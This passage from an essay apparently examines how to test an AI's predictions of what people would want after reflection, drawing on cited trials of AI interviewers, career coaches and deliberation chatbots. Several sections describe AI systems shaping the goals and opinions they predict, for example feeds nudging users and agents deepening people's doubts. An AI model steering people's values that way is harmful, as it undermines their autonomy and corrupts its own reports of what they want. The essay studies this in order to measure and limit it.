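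People get used to things, so an endorsement after a change may be weak evidence of what the person wanted before it. The news experiment provides a small hint of this. Among people who had not chosen to read the recommended article but had to read it anyway, those with the "ideal" recommendation were more inclined to read similar articles in future (by 0.27 points on the seven-point scale). They may have discovered that they liked such articles, or they may have wanted to think their time had been well spent.

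Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating Hudson's study, in which half the students unknowingly worked on a trait they hadn't chosen, and asking everyone whose traits changed whether they would go back. If 90% of those who got the change they had chosen would keep it, and so would 80% of those who got a different one, then most of the approval would have followed almost any change. Only the ten-point gap would be connected with what people had wanted. The comparison would work best for conscientiousness, since the tasks for emotional stability didn't help students who hadn't chosen it.

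Such approval can sometimes be trusted. A man who learns to like peaty whisky really does like it, and he may have needed several glasses to find out. The problem arises when a person would approve of either outcome. If Ruth becomes calm, she may be glad of it, but if she stays nervous, she may come to value her nerves for keeping her careful. An AI could predict both reactions correctly and still not know which version of Ruth to listen to. More accurate predictions wouldn't help, because the two versions wouldn't disagree about any fact.

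It would therefore help to ask people beforehand as well. In January, Ruth might read a fair description of the calmer Ruth, including the sloppier preparation, and say she would be happy to become her. If the calmer Ruth later agrees, the two judgements support each other. If only the later Ruth approves, her approval is about as convincing as that of someone who is glad she took a drug she would once have refused.

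### When the AI shapes the answer it predicted

An AI can also make its own prediction come true. Brown imagines Hao, a bisexual man in a long marriage to a woman, whose feed begins to show him posts aimed at gay and bisexual people. He infers that his online behaviour resembles theirs, and starts to want to explore that side of himself. A system that had predicted this desire would seem to have modelled him accurately, although he might never have had the desire without the feed. He might also be wrong about why he saw the posts, which could have been chosen because of where he lives.

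Influence can also make a prediction less likely to come true. Another of Brown's characters, Farah, is a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts for conservative women. The posts annoy her, and she sees less of her conservative relatives as a result.

Even the way an AI asks questions can influence people. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations from a randomised trial in which people spent four days thinking about their careers. Some talked to an AI agent, while others answered nearly identical questions on a form. In the larger of the trial's two samples, those who talked to the agent finished slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful.

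The form asked for each decision once, whereas the agent asked again when people hesitated. The people it pressed most ended up with the most doubts, but they may have been the least certain to begin with, so the pressing didn't necessarily cause their doubts. The trial itself was randomised, however, and it suggests that an AI which interviews people about their goals in order to predict them may make those goals less settled.

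An assistant can instead make people more likely to pursue a goal. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) reports a trial with 517 people. Two weeks later, people who had talked to an AI career coach reported more progress than people who had no support (*d* = 0.33). They did not report significantly more progress than people who had filled in a written questionnaire, but they felt more accountable. If the AI predicts that Ruth will stick to her goal, and she does so because she feels she has to answer to the AI, the correct prediction doesn't show that the AI understood her values.

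Having a different AI do the interviews might not solve the problem. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six language models from different companies, either about policy proposals or, in the comparison group, about travel. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. The six models had very similar effects. If two models push people in the same direction, one can't serve as an independent check on the other.

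In the same experiment, the average changes in opinion tended to resemble those in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals, so the models may have been partly informing people and not merely steering them. But the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, and the conversations with the models didn't.

As a simple precaution, researchers could seal the AI's predictions and collect the answers on paper or through a plain form. They could then show the predictions to a random half of the participants to measure the AI's influence. Suppose the AI predicts that certain people will probably give up a goal. If 70% of those who read the prediction give it up, compared with 40% of those who don't read it, the AI's influence is 30 percentage points. Only answers from people who didn't see the predictions should count towards the AI's accuracy.

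Predictions are harder to keep sealed once people use the system every day. An assistant that predicts Ruth will want to be calmer will choose different articles, reminders and questions for her than one that doesn't, even if it never tells her why. Its designers would have to stop it from using its predictions with some users for months, and those users would get a worse service if the predictions were good.

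### From six months to the distant future

An AI could pass all of these tests and still be badly wrong about what people would want after a long extrapolation. In the toy model of repeated self-change, rules that gave nearly the same results after one round gave very different results after twenty. A six-month trial can rule out a method that gets the first round wrong, but it can't distinguish between methods whose results differ only in later rounds.

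Researchers could at least measure how quickly the predictions get worse. They could have the AI make predictions about the same people one month, six months and five years ahead, or after those people have received one, five and twenty pieces of information. If its errors were already as large as the baseline's by the second year, there would be no reason to use it to predict the two-hundredth. Slow growth in the errors would be encouraging, though they could still grow faster beyond the tested range.

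Historical cases could test extrapolation over longer periods, but a modern language model has been trained on accounts of what happened since. If we gave it the letters of a slaveholder from 1820 and asked what he would have wanted if he had known more, it could give the answer we approve of without extrapolating anything. Jang and colleagues had a milder form of this problem, since all six models had learned the result of the real poll. Giving the plant a fictional name didn't bring any model more than two points closer to that result, so this knowledge probably doesn't explain the errors. With slavery, the knowledge would be much harder to disguise. We also don't have the slaveholder's own informed opinion to check the answer against, only the opinions of people born later.

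Failure over a short period is more informative than success, but a defender could reasonably reply that an improved person's wishes could be easier to predict than an ordinary person's next decision. Yudkowsky's example is a man who is undecided between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would move to Australia if he were nicer. The reply is fair only if the AI reported beforehand that it was unsure which city the man would choose as he is now. If it confidently predicted Detroit and he moved to Salt Lake City, its confidence about Australia should count for less.
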